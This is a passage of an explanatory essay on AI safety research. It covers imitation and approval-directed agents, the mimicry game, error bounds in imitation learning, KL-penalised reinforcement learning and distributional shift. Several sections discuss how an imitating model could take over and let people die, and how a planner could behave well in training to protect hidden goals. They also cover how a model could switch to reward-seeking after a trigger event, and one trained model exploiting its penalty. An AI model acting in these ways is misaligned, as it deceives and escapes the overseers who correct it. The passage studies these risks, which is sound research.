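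Christiano could not say exactly what makes a preference narrow. A person choosing a chess move, for example, may have preferences about the move itself, about keeping a bishop, about winning the game, about the respect a win would bring, and about leading a fulfilling life. He did not know how far an agent could go from the narrowest of these preferences toward the broadest before small errors became dangerous.

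### The robustness argument

A system needs only a vague idea of people to predict that its user would not approve of being killed, would not do the killing and does not want it done. Christiano argued that an act-based agent would produce a terrible outcome only if its designers got its model of the user badly wrong. He described a "massive crater" of good-enough interpretations of human preferences around the right one. A system that starts with any of these interpretations will ask the user what to do without manipulating the answer, and the answers will gradually correct its other mistakes.

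The argument gives no measure of how wide the crater is, or of how many questions it takes to reach the middle.

Christiano admitted that all three designs have only as much foresight as their user. A user who cannot see that a plan will end badly in ten years will approve of it, might well have suggested it, and prefers it now. He thought this limit was partly why the agents are robust, since they do not take actions that people cannot understand. But it also means that users must be roughly as intelligent as their machines.

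He thought this might be realistic because users can get help from other act-based agents, delegate decisions to people they trust, and take days over a decision that a machine makes in seconds. He meant the arrangement to last, at most, until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable than it was then.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Carey's

Yudkowsky thought the argument too optimistic. According to Christiano's comment on Arbital, the objection was that a system that predicts humans might learn a generalisation such as "the human takes and approves of actions that maximise expected utility". To apply this rule, the system has to estimate the human's values, prior beliefs and way of making decisions, and it will get them slightly wrong. The action that maximises the slightly wrong utility function might kill the user.

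Christiano was "not impressed". He argued that a prediction that the user would endorse being killed is a bad one, and looks comically bad to a human. The important question is how hard it is for a machine to notice that the prediction is bad, or at least uncertain. He allowed that people might find this easy only because they are humans predicting other humans, but he still felt "pretty good" about the argument.

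Ryan Carey commented that the argument seemed right for actions drawn from the range of things humans do, but not for actions that an optimiser selects. Suppose a model of the user's approval wrongly gives the highest score to one human-like action in a million. A system that draws a human-like action at random will hit an error about once in a million decisions, but one that searches a billion candidates for the highest score will find about a thousand errors and will probably choose one of them nearly every time.

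Carey's point therefore separates designs that Christiano had grouped together. An imitator can sample actions from its model of a human, whereas an approval-directed agent searches for the action with the highest predicted approval, and a narrow value learner searches in a similar way. MIRI's quantilizers are a compromise between sampling and searching, because they pick at random from the better actions in a human-like range. Yudkowsky's objection applies to imitators too, because the error he describes is in the model of the human, and sampling from that model does not correct it.

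### The mimicry game

Imitating a human at a task is often harder than doing the task. Christiano thought approval-direction suited weak systems, which are unlikely to fool the user, and imitation suited very powerful ones, which can do whatever a human does. Real systems would be strong in some ways and weak in others, so a system might be able to manipulate its user without being able to imitate a human. For this case, Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* proposes a game in which the human does the task in a way the machine can copy.

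The players are Hugh, a human; Arthur, the AI system in training; and Eva, another AI system that acts as evaluator. The task might be to write an explanatory document of a certain quality.

1. Hugh and Arthur each produce an output.
2. Eva guesses which output came from which player.
3. If the guess is right, Eva's score is 1 and Arthur's is −1. If it is wrong, the scores are reversed.
4. Hugh must always accomplish the task, but among the ways of doing so he looks for one that Eva will attribute to Arthur.
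5. They repeat this, and all three adjust, until no player can do any better.

Arthur learns the task without being told what it is, because Hugh always succeeds and a failure would show Eva which output was Arthur's. The design extends generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce data that a second network cannot tell from real data. In Christiano's extension, Hugh, the source of the real data, cooperates.

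Neither Arthur's score nor Eva's depends on anything outside the game, so neither has a reason to bring about a particular outcome there. Hugh is also very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so a catastrophic action would identify Arthur at once if Eva can recognise it.

### When the game succeeds

Christiano described what Arthur can learn as the "intersection" of Arthur's and Hugh's abilities, relative to Eva. A classifier that Eva learns sorts the ways of doing the task into a set *H*, which Eva attributes to Hugh, and a set *A*, which Eva attributes to Arthur. The intersection can do the task if Eva cannot learn any division into *H* and *A* for which both of these hold:

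- Hugh cannot learn to do the task in a way that belongs to *A*.
- Arthur cannot learn to do the task in a way that belongs to *H*.

The argument starts from the case where the game has settled down and Arthur still fails. Under the rules, Hugh succeeds, and by assumption Eva can tell success from failure, so she can tell the two players apart. Her classifier then divides the ways of doing the task into *H* and *A*. If Arthur could find a successful method in *H*, Arthur would use it to fool Eva, and if Hugh could find one in *A*, he would switch to it. Since the game has settled, neither can, so Eva has learned a division of the kind the definition rules out. Therefore, if Eva cannot learn such a division, Arthur ends up doing the task.

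In Christiano's example, Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl. The task is to cross a room, and Eva can see how each player moves. She can sort the two methods in four ways.

| Eva attributes walking to | Eva attributes crawling to | Hugh can only walk | Hugh can also crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugh | Arthur | neither can fool Eva | Hugh crawls and fools Eva |
| Arthur | Hugh | both fool Eva | both fool Eva |
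| Hugh | Hugh | Arthur fools Eva | Arthur fools Eva |
| Arthur | Arthur | Hugh fools Eva | Hugh fools Eva |

If Hugh can only walk, the sorting in the first row blocks the game, and Arthur does not learn to cross the room even though Arthur is able to. If Hugh can also crawl, no sorting blocks the game. In general, one method that both players can learn is enough to prevent blocking, because Eva has to put that method in either *H* or *A*, and either way one of the players can use it to fool Eva.

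The result also depends on what Eva can detect. If Eva sees only where the players end up, walking and crawling look the same to her, and the game succeeds even if Hugh can only walk.

### What the argument assumes

Eva must be able to tell success from failure, which is easy for crossing a room and hard for explaining a difficult subject well. Her judgments must also be clear enough for Hugh to know what to change. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* gives the example of a video game in which a human player sometimes collects a star, which the machine cannot learn to do. Eva may then learn that whoever collects a star is human. A machine trained against that rule keeps trying for stars and may score very few points, although it could have scored as well as the human by other means. Hugh can fix this by no longer collecting stars, but only if he finds out Eva's rule.

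The essay compares the game with an algorithm that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published in 2004. The algorithm assumes that the evaluator considers only weighted sums of given features and that the learner can maximise any such sum as well as the human can. Under these assumptions, the learner always matches the human. Christiano wanted to drop the second assumption, so he needed Hugh to adapt.

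The argument also assumes that the game converges. If Eva trains only against Arthur's latest strategy, the two can cycle, with Eva losing every time. Christiano suggested training Eva against all of Arthur's earlier strategies, for which the theory of online learning has strong guarantees. If Eva chooses among a million fixed classifiers, for example, the usual regret bound puts her average regret below 1 per cent after roughly 140,000 rounds, up to a constant factor. But no bound covers how long Hugh takes to find a method that Arthur can copy, or how long Arthur takes to learn it.

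So the condition describes where the game can end but doesn't limit how many demonstrations it takes to get there. It also doesn't cover partial success, such as an Arthur that does the task properly nine times in ten.

Christiano meant to combine the game with counterfactual oversight, so it would rarely be played in practice. When the system does call on Hugh, he does not see Arthur's action. He consults Eva and produces his own action, which Eva compares with Arthur's.

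Many safety researchers had ignored imitation because they expected that an imitator would not exceed human ability. Christiano replied that the human demonstrator can use AI systems, so the imitator may learn to do things that no unaided human can.

### MIRI's robust human imitation

Taylor and colleagues came to imitation through the problem of inductive ambiguity. They considered making "consult a human operator for advice" the system's whole objective, rather than having it ask only about unclear cases. The system would aim to do what a trusted human would have done, given some time to think. If it did so correctly, the outcome would be no worse than if the human had had the system's abilities.

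Imitation of a human is hard to specify as an objective. If a system is scored on knowing what the human would have done, it might operate on the human's brain to find out. Taylor and colleagues asked for a measurable objective on which a system scores higher the better it imitates the human.

In MIRI's formal version of the problem, a system receives a question in ordinary language and has to answer as a particular person would. It can train on a large collection of questions that the person has already answered. MIRI asked how to train it with "some sort of statistical guarantee" that it eventually gives good answers robustly. Christiano had specified a number of questions a day, a limit on the predictor's loss and a definition of a bad day. MIRI's version specifies none of these, nor what counts as a good answer, so nobody could say that a particular theorem had solved it.

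They considered two training methods that were new at the time. One was adversarial training, as in the mimicry game but without a cooperating human. Christiano's assumption about Eva fails if the evaluator understands grammar but not content, and the system will then learn to give grammatical answers that may be incorrect.

The other method was the variational autoencoder, which trains one network to produce an output from hidden variables and a second to recover the hidden variables from the output. Taylor and colleagues pointed out that it can efficiently imitate only "reversible" algorithms, roughly those whose hidden steps can be worked out from the result. What people do isn't always reversible. For example, someone can multiply two large primes and write down only the product, from which the primes are very hard to recover. Taylor and colleagues asked whether adding the right information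 to the output, such as the primes themselves, could make more tasks reversible.

They also doubted that imitation would work for the hardest tasks. To imitate an engineer designing a new kind of jet engine, a system might need a detailed psychological model of the engineer, and learning that model could be much harder than learning to design engines.

### Theorems on imitation learning

The theory of imitation learning already had error bounds in 2016, though for simpler settings. Cohen and colleagues recount a 2010 result by Ross and Bagnell about a learner trained only on situations that the demonstrator gets into. If the learner errs at a rate ε in those situations, it makes at most *T*²ε errors over a task of *T* steps. This is because a mistake can happen at any step and may take the learner somewhere the demonstrator never went, where it may get every remaining step wrong. For 100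 steps and an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the bound is ten errors. If the environment lets the learner recover from its mistakes, a better training scheme reduces the bound to *T*ε, or 0.1 errors.

Choosing when to ask the expert also saves labels. In 2014, Judah and colleagues assumed realizability and reduced the number of labels needed from the order of *T*³/ε to the order of *T* log(*T*³/ε), where ε is now the error allowed over a whole episode. With 100 steps and ε at 1 per cent, the number falls from a hundred million to about 1,800, up to constant factors. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) also bounds the total number of questions a learner asks an expert over many episodes.

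These bounds concern environments that restart. They suit a driver who gets a new car after every crash, but not a sales representative writing to a client, because the client's goodwill cannot be reset. Cohen and colleagues' learner, which acts only where its leading models of the demonstrator agree, needs no restarts. One of their theorems limits how far events can drift from what would have happened with the demonstrator in charge. This drift, measured as the expected evidence that would distinguish the two courses of events, grows at most as *t* to the power 2/3 over *t* steps, so the average drift per step goes to zero. The limit holds as long as the true model stays among the leading ones.

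### Error growth in language models

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in text that people have written. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, treat this as a special case of behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. The model trains on human text but continues its own text when generating, so Ross and Bagnell's worry applies. An early mistake could lead the model to produce text unlike anything in the training data.

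Whether errors must grow with sequence length depends on realizability. Dylan Foster and colleagues proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that they need not grow if realizability holds and training uses log loss. With |Π| models in the class and *n* training sequences, the squared Hellinger distance between the learned and true distributions over whole sequences is at most 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/*n*, with probability at least 1 − δ. This distance limits how much worse the learned model's output can be. For a million models, 100,000 sequences and δ = 0.01, the average loss of quality is at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, for sequences of ten tokens or ten thousand.

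No class of models contains the true distribution of human text, so realizability fails. Rohatgi and colleagues showed that the trained model's squared distance from the true distribution can then be larger than that of the best model in the class by a factor proportional to the text's length *H*. They also showed that no training method that adds up a loss token by token can avoid this in general.

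*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a single adjustable parameter. In most contexts the right text is a series of fair coin flips, and a parameter of 0 fits. In one context in 10,000, the right text is 10,000 ones in a row, and a parameter of 1 fits. The rare context contributes loss at each of its 10,000 tokens, which makes up for its rarity, so training settles on 1, and more data would not help. Each coin flip in the ordinary contexts then comes out as a one 50.25 per cent of the time. Over 10,000 flips, this adds 25 extra ones, or half a standard deviation, which makes ordinary texts noticeably off. A parameter of 0 would have been wrong only in the rare context.

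A learner with unlimited computing power can keep the factor constant. For a class of simple models with two possible tokens, Jiang and colleagues found an efficient algorithm whose factor grows at most as √*H*. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, they also proved that no efficient algorithm that must pick a model from the class can do better in general. At 10,000 tokens, the factor is about 100 instead of 10,000, up to constants. *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (2026) adds that the growth depends on the error measure, and analyses a measure that matches what log loss minimises.

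In experiments, errors do lead to more errors. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave language models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. Each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models did the first step almost perfectly, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per step would have an even chance of getting through about 69.

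To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns. With a fully correct record, accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat below its starting value. The more wrong totals they inserted, the further it fell. They suggest that because models are trained to continue text in the most likely way, a record full of errors makes further errors more likely. Larger models were no less affected, but models that reason at length before answering were not affected. One of these, GPT-5, carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites a similar finding about conversations, that models do not recover once they go wrong.

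When one language model learns from another, developers can correct the learner on its own mistakes. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives the old quadratic bound for a student that sees only its teacher's text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes and the teacher supplies the right continuation at each point the student reaches. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) traces this method back to imitation learning. A human teacher would have to supply these continuations token by token, which runs into the shortage of human feedback that Christiano started from.

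### Whether an imitator would be safe

In *AI Magazine* in November 2025, Cohen and Hutter defended a claim close to Christiano's crater example. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person, so it could not be an advanced imitator, which is by definition a good one.

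David Krueger's argument, one of the six they reject, resembles Yudkowsky's objection. It says that an imitator might learn to "achieve this goal optimally" because that may be a simpler idea than "achieve this goal as a human would". They answer that the model has to fit all the data. Even a person who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper behaves nothing like an optimiser that seizes the world's resources to make sure the paper is good. A model that predicts human behaviour in most situations and perfect optimisation in a few would be needlessly complicated.

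Yudkowsky also argued that anything able to imitate human planning must contain a planner, which might plan to take over. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planner inside an imitator only outputs a plan, and nothing carries it out. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a planner that behaves well during training to protect its own goals. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a planner does nothing in training except approve the imitation, which "a rock could do", so further training should replace it with something simpler. They are less sure of this second reply because it depends on how the network is built.

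Cohen and Hutter disagree with Christiano about simulations. A model of the world has to specify where in the world its data come from, which takes many bits. Christiano argued that simulators who care only about important decisions could reproduce the data with a shorter description. In the discussion of Michael Cohen's 2021 post, Kosoy came to agree that this could shorten the description a lot. Cohen and Hutter answer that a model can directly specify that the data come from an important decision and leave out the simulators, which makes the description shorter still.

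Their basic argument has a gap, because no human has ever had total control over humanity and so no training data show what a human would do with it. A system that gained such power, through its speed or the number of its copies, would have to extrapolate, and some humans in that position might well choose to rule. The argument is stronger if many imitators gain influence slowly and none suddenly has far more power than a person.

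### Optimising on top of an imitator

The argument also applies only to systems that do nothing but imitate. Developers usually train a language model further, by reinforcement learning, to produce outputs that people or automatic tests rate highly. Bengio and colleagues warn that training on human ratings rewards outputs for their effect on the rater. To keep the model's behaviour close to human behaviour, developers penalise it for moving away from the original imitator. The penalty is the KL divergence, which is the amount of evidence, in bits, that the actions are expected to give that the new model chose them rather than the imitator.

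*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail when the imitator is an ideal Bayesian mixture over programs, where each extra bit of length halves a program's prior weight. In the proof, *E* can be any simple event that has not happened yet, such as the system's first e-mail to the White House.

1. Take any program that models the human and add the instruction "after *E*, do whatever earns nearly the most reward". Suppose this makes the program Δ bits longer.
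2. The new program starts with at least 2 to the power −Δ of the old one's weight.
3. Until *E* happens, the two make the same predictions, so no amount of data about the human can change the ratio between their weights.
4. After *E*, the imitator still gives reward-seeking at least that share of its belief. By the mixture bound, a policy that seeks reward for the rest of its life has a total penalty of at most about Δ bits.

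This makes Carey's distinction precise. If Δ is 300, a system that samples from the imitator may have only a 2⁻³⁰⁰ chance of starting to seek reward in this way, whereas a system that optimises can do so every time with a penalty of 300 bits. More training data hardly helps, because it only slightly increases the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened.

Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model, Mixtral-8x7B, by reinforcement learning with such a penalty. The original model tended not to assign very low probability to simple behaviour, and the trained model exploited this, with results that were bad but not catastrophic.

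They propose fixing this by replacing the Bayesian imitator with the learner from Cohen and colleagues' earlier paper, which asks for help when it is unsure. Any action the human would never take then carries an infinite penalty, as long as the true model is among the learner's leading models. The exact version of this learner requires too much computation to run, and in 2024 nobody had an approximation good enough to test the proposal on a language model.

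## Distributional shift in Concrete Problems in AI Safety

An imitator with total control over humanity would be an extreme case of distributional shift. Amodei and colleagues worried about more ordinary cases, such as a cleaning robot that encounters an office pet for the first time and tries to wash it with soap.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes the problem with two probability distributions. The designers train a model on examples from one distribution, *p*₀, and its users then apply it to inputs from another, *p*\*. The designers have many correct labels for *p*₀ and few or none for *p*\*. They want the model to often perform well on *p*\* and to detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or request human input.

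The second aim matters because a confident error can go unnoticed. If a medical classifier gives a wrong diagnosis with high confidence, nobody sends the case to a doctor for review. A safety check can fail in the same way if it relies on a trained model, such as one that judges whether a robot's route is clear.

### MIRI's stricter standard

Taylor and colleagues saw the same technical challenge in distributional shift and inductive ambiguity identification, but they defined the latter more broadly, to include cases where the training data do not settle what the system should be rewarded for. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" puts those cases under scalable oversight.

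The two groups differ more on what would count as success. A system that gets 99 per cent of its decisions on *p*\* right and flags 90 per cent of its errors would be good progress on both the Google Brain paper's aims, but it would fail MIRI's standard if even one unflagged error were significant.

The Google Brain setting is easier than KWIK learning because the inputs come from a single fixed distribution rather than an adversary, but harder because the learner may never receive a label from *p*\*. A KWIK learner receives a label each time it outputs "don't know".

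### Importance weighting

Under the covariate shift assumption, the inputs change but the relation between inputs and correct outputs stays the same. In symbols, *p*₀(*y*|*x*) = *p*\*(*y*|*x*), where *x* is the input and *y* the output. Designers can then make the training data stand in for the test data by giving each training example the weight

*w*(*x*) = *p*\*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*).

If people with a certain accent supply 10 per cent of a speech system's training recordings but make up 50 per cent of its users, each of their recordings gets a weight of five. The average weighted loss on *p*₀ equals the average loss on *p*\*, because multiplying *p*₀(*x*) by the weight gives *p*\*(*x*). Designers who know both input distributions can therefore estimate performance on *p*\* without test labels and retrain the model on the weighted examples.

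However, a few examples may receive most of the total weight. Suppose the input is a single number that follows a normal distribution with variance 1, and its mean is 0 in training and *m* in use. The weight is then e^(*mx* − *m*²/2), which averages 1 over the training data. The average of e^(2*mx*) over the training data is e^(2*m*²), and multiplying it by e^(−*m*²) gives a mean squared weight of e^(*m*²). As a rule of thumb, dividing the number of examples by e^(*m*²) gives the number of unweighted examples from *p*\* that would be equally informative.

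| Difference in means, *m* | Mean squared weight | What 10,000 examples are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 7,800 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 3,700 |
| 2 | 55 | 180 |
| 3 | 8,100 | about 1 |

Small shifts in many features add up. If the means of 100 independent features each shift by 0.3, the squared shifts sum to 9, so the loss is the same as for a single shift of 3. A change in spread can be worse, because the mean squared weight is infinite if the standard deviation in deployment is at least √2 times the one in training.

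Importance weighting does not help the tank classifier. Its training set contains no American tanks in sunshine, so *p*₀ is zero for those pictures and no weight can make up for their absence.

Amodei and colleagues were especially concerned that nobody can test the covariate shift assumption without labels from *p*\*. If the Soviets disguise their tanks, a picture that would once have shown an American tank may now show a Soviet one. The new pictures may look just like the old ones, so the system will fail silently.

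A designer could instead assume that the frequency of each label changes but the inputs that go with each label do not. Suppose 90 per cent of people with a disease cough and 10 per cent of people without it do. If 30 per cent of patients at a new clinic cough, the assumption implies that 25 per cent of the clinic's patients have the disease. This assumption is easier to test. For example, it must be false if 95 per cent of the patients cough, because even if all of them had the disease, only 90 per cent would cough.

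### Well-specified models

If the model family is well-specified (the paper's term for realizability), the same model is best on both *p*₀ and *p*\*. The designer's only remaining concern is having too little data to identify that model.

Suppose the true rule is *y* = *x*² and the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The least-squares line through the data is *y* = *x* − 1/6, which is never off by more than 1/6 in that range. But at *x* = 3 it predicts about 2.8, when the answer is 9. A quadratic curve fitted to three different examples with exact labels would give the right answer everywhere.

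A model family that the training data don't rule out may still be wrong outside the range they cover. The paper suggests using very expressive families, such as large neural networks or even the set of all Turing machines, which represents every possible computer program. But a finite amount of data is only enough to choose among programs up to some length, and the program that describes nature might be longer.

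A larger family of rules also contains more that fit the training data but disagree on other inputs, which makes predictions on those inputs uncertain. To measure this uncertainty in a neural network, Concrete Problems in AI Safety proposes bootstrapping, or training several copies on random resamples of the data and comparing their predictions. This resembles KWIK's disagreement test and is more practical, but it lacks KWIK's guarantee.

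### Partially specified models

Economists often make assumptions about only part of a distribution instead of modelling all of it. In the paper's example, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. The noise must average zero for every input, but its distribution can otherwise take any form.

With one input, the model is *y* = *wx* + *v*, where *v* is the noise. Multiplying both sides by *x* and averaging removes the noise term and leaves

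average of *xy* = *w* × average of *x*².

A designer can therefore calculate *w* from two averages using the method of moments, which fits a model by matching averages instead of describing the whole distribution. If *x* is the length of a delivery in kilometres and *y* is the time it takes, the method works even if times vary more for long deliveries. The same *w* still minimises the squared prediction error if the company starts to take mostly long deliveries.

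The assumption fails if the long deliveries use a motorway, because a kilometre takes less time there. The company can check whether the errors average zero at each distance in its records, but not at distances it has never driven. Amodei and colleagues considered the approach promising but asked whether it could handle complex problems, or whether it would work only in simple cases or with very cautious predictions.

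### Estimating error without labels

A designer could also give up on accurate predictions for *p*\* and only estimate how often the model is wrong there. This can work even when the new data look completely different from the training data, because the correct estimate is then a high error rate.

One way to do this is to compare several classifiers and assume their errors are independent given the true label. For example, three tank classifiers might each output +1 for American and −1 for Soviet, and each be equally likely to err on either type. A classifier's edge is twice its accuracy minus 1, so 90 per cent accuracy gives an edge of 0.8. The average product of two classifiers' outputs equals the product of their edges.

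Suppose these averages are 0.48 for the first and second classifiers, 0.32 for the first and third, and 0.24 for the second and third. The first classifier's squared edge is then 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64. If the classifiers are better than chance, its edge is 0.8, which gives an accuracy of 90 per cent without using any labelled pictures.

With a fourth classifier, the designer can partly test the independence assumption by checking whether the product of the averages for pairs 1–2 and 3–4 equals the product for pairs 1–3 and 2–4. But this test does not detect the failure in the tank story. If all four classifiers measure brightness, they always agree, so the averages are all 1 and the classifiers pass the test. The estimated accuracy is then 100 per cent, even if brightness has nothing to do with tank type on *p*\*.

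### Training on several distributions

The simplest method is to train on many different distributions and hope that the model will also work on a new one. Concrete Problems in AI Safety gives the example of speech recognition, where one of its authors had found that this worked. The method assumes that the new distribution differs from the old ones in roughly the ways they differ from each other. Designers can test this assumption by leaving one distribution out of training, but the test covers only the kinds of shift they thought to include in their data.

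"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls for systems that detect unfamiliar inputs and respond to them sensibly. Asking a person for help may take too long, or it may be unclear what to ask. A robot that cannot make out an instruction could instead move closer to the speaker, and one that is unsure about a chemical reaction could try it in a controlled setting. Amodei and colleagues knew of little research on such responses.

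### Contracts and statistical assurances

Programmers rely on contracts between pieces of software. A sorting function, for example, is guaranteed to return any list of numbers in order, so other programs can use it without knowing how it works. Most machine-learning systems are guaranteed to perform well only if the training and test distributions are identical, which is rare in practice and hard to check.

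The paper proposes "machine learning with contracts", which means building systems whose guarantees hold under weaker conditions that are easier to reason about. A partially specified model requires the training and test distributions to match only in the respects that the model describes. Reachability analysis optimises a system's performance provided that a known cautious policy can always return it to a safe region. Model repair alters a trained model to give it certain safety properties.

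*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* calls for more than experiments. For failures on unfamiliar data, it says that having "statistical assurances about how often they'll happen" seems critical. It also calls for models that can estimate bounds on their own performance on new distributions. These aims are close to MIRI's, but the paper states no theorem to prove and no limit on the number of failures.

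### The speech recognition challenge

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes training a state-of-the-art speech recogniser on a standard dataset and testing it on noisy and accented speech. The recogniser may make many mistakes on the new recordings, but its confidence must be well calibrated, meaning that about 80 per cent of the transcriptions given 80 per cent confidence are correct. Improving calibration must not worsen its performance on the original data. Existing recognisers were usually overconfident when they got unfamiliar speech wrong.

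Success on speech alone would not show that the method works elsewhere. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* said that a single method would inspire more confidence if it also worked on vision and on judging the sentiment of a text. It also suggested an environment in which an agent has to interpret speech as part of a larger task and respond to its own estimates of its error. In January 2017, Amodei's *Opportunities for Practical Safety Research in OpenAI Universe* listed distributional shift among the topics to work on using OpenAI's new platform for training agents.

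Speech recognisers later improved greatly on the first aim. OpenAI trained Whisper, released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of varied audio from the internet. On other speech datasets, it made about 55 per cent fewer errors on average than a recogniser that matched it on the standard LibriSpeech dataset. This result supports training on many distributions, but it does not meet the original challenge, because Whisper was not trained on a standard dataset.

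The second aim proved harder. Koenecke and colleagues (2024) found in *Careless Whisper* that about 1 per cent of the transcriptions they examined contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. Someone reading only the transcript has no obvious way to spot them.

### Benchmarks of real-world shift

Even a small shift can reduce accuracy. Recht and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set of photographs for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on the original test set.

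*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) is a collection of ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice. In one, a classifier has to tell whether an image of tissue contains a tumour. With ordinary training, a classifier was right 93 per cent of the time on new images from the hospitals that supplied its training data, but only 70 per cent of the time on images from another hospital. Across the collection, methods designed for distributional shift did not close such gaps. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) similarly found in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well as the specialised methods.

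Calibration can also get worse under distributional shift. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) measured the average gap between an image classifier's confidence and its accuracy, which was 16.5 percentage points for one network. Temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a single well-chosen number, reduced the gap to 1.3 points. But Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) showed in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that this correction often stops working as the inputs move away from the training data. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks kept calibration better, although it also got worse under strong shifts.

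### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A system could also try to recognise inputs that do not come from *p*₀. A few months after the Google Brain paper, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed a simple baseline that treats an input as suspicious if the network's highest class probability is low. This does better than chance because networks tend to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs, but the probability itself can be very misleading. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91 per cent.

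Modelling *p*₀(*x*) directly can fail to detect unfamiliar inputs, though it seems more principled because such inputs should have a low probability. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick and colleagues (2018) trained such models on photographs of animals and vehicles. The models gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like those they had trained on. This is also a problem for importance weighting, which relies on estimates of the same probabilities.

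Fang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that in several settings no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs reliably. The learner trains only on familiar data, and that data is the same whatever unfamiliar inputs come later.

Suppose familiar inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and a detector can flag either all numbers above a threshold or all numbers below a threshold. If the unfamiliar inputs are near 5, the detector should flag high numbers, and if they are near −5, it should flag low ones. The training data are identical in both cases, so any learner will choose wrongly in at least one of them. Allowing the detector to flag everything outside the range from 0 to 1 solves the problem.

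A richer set of rules does not help if familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. If the unfamiliar inputs can also fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best inputs to flag depend on where the unfamiliar ones are concentrated, and the training data contain no information about that. Fang and colleagues also proved that detection is learnable under some conditions, for example when the number of possible inputs is finite, familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, and the set of rules is rich enough. Their impossibility results therefore rule out a general-purpose detector, but not a detector for a particular application that its designers know more about.

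### Calibration of language models

It is hard to say what *p*₀ is for a language model trained on much of the internet, let alone whether a question falls outside it. Researchers instead test the second aim directly by asking a model how likely its answer is to be right.

Training can damage a model's calibration, the match between its confidence and its accuracy. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI reported that the average gap between the two on a set of multiple-choice questions was 0.7 percentage points before the model's final stages of training and 7.4 points afterwards.

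ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, and choosing at random among four answers with a stated confidence of 25 per cent scores 0.1875 on average.

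Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than random choice. They were not necessarily all badly calibrated, because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time and always states 60 per cent is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.24. However, a calibrated model cannot score above 0.25 on average, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score of 0.367 shows serious miscalibration.

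Calibration depends heavily on how hard the questions are. In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. This is a problem for a system that is supposed to refer hard cases to people, because those are the cases where overconfidence is greatest.

Open mathematical problems are an extreme case, since there are no known answers to learn from. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50 per cent chance of settling. Of these, 87 were clearly stated and still open. The model's average estimate was 61.7 per cent, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine. Letting the model choose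 the problems probably widened the gap, because it was more likely to choose problems whose difficulty it underestimated.

The estimates were still useful for ranking. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures it gave at least a 75 per cent chance, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use the estimates to decide what to try first, but a system that used them to decide when it can act without asking would usually be wrong.

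### Whether models say they do not know

A model also has to act on its uncertainty. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) tested this with questions that have no answer or that a model should not answer directly. A response counted as an abstention if the model admitted ignorance, expressed strong uncertainty or pointed out a problem with the question. Training models to reason at length made them 24 per cent worse at abstaining on average.

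*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) presents evidence that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but often do not say so in their answers. If this holds more widely, models sometimes fail because they do not report what they have already detected, and getting them to report it is easier than teaching them to detect it.

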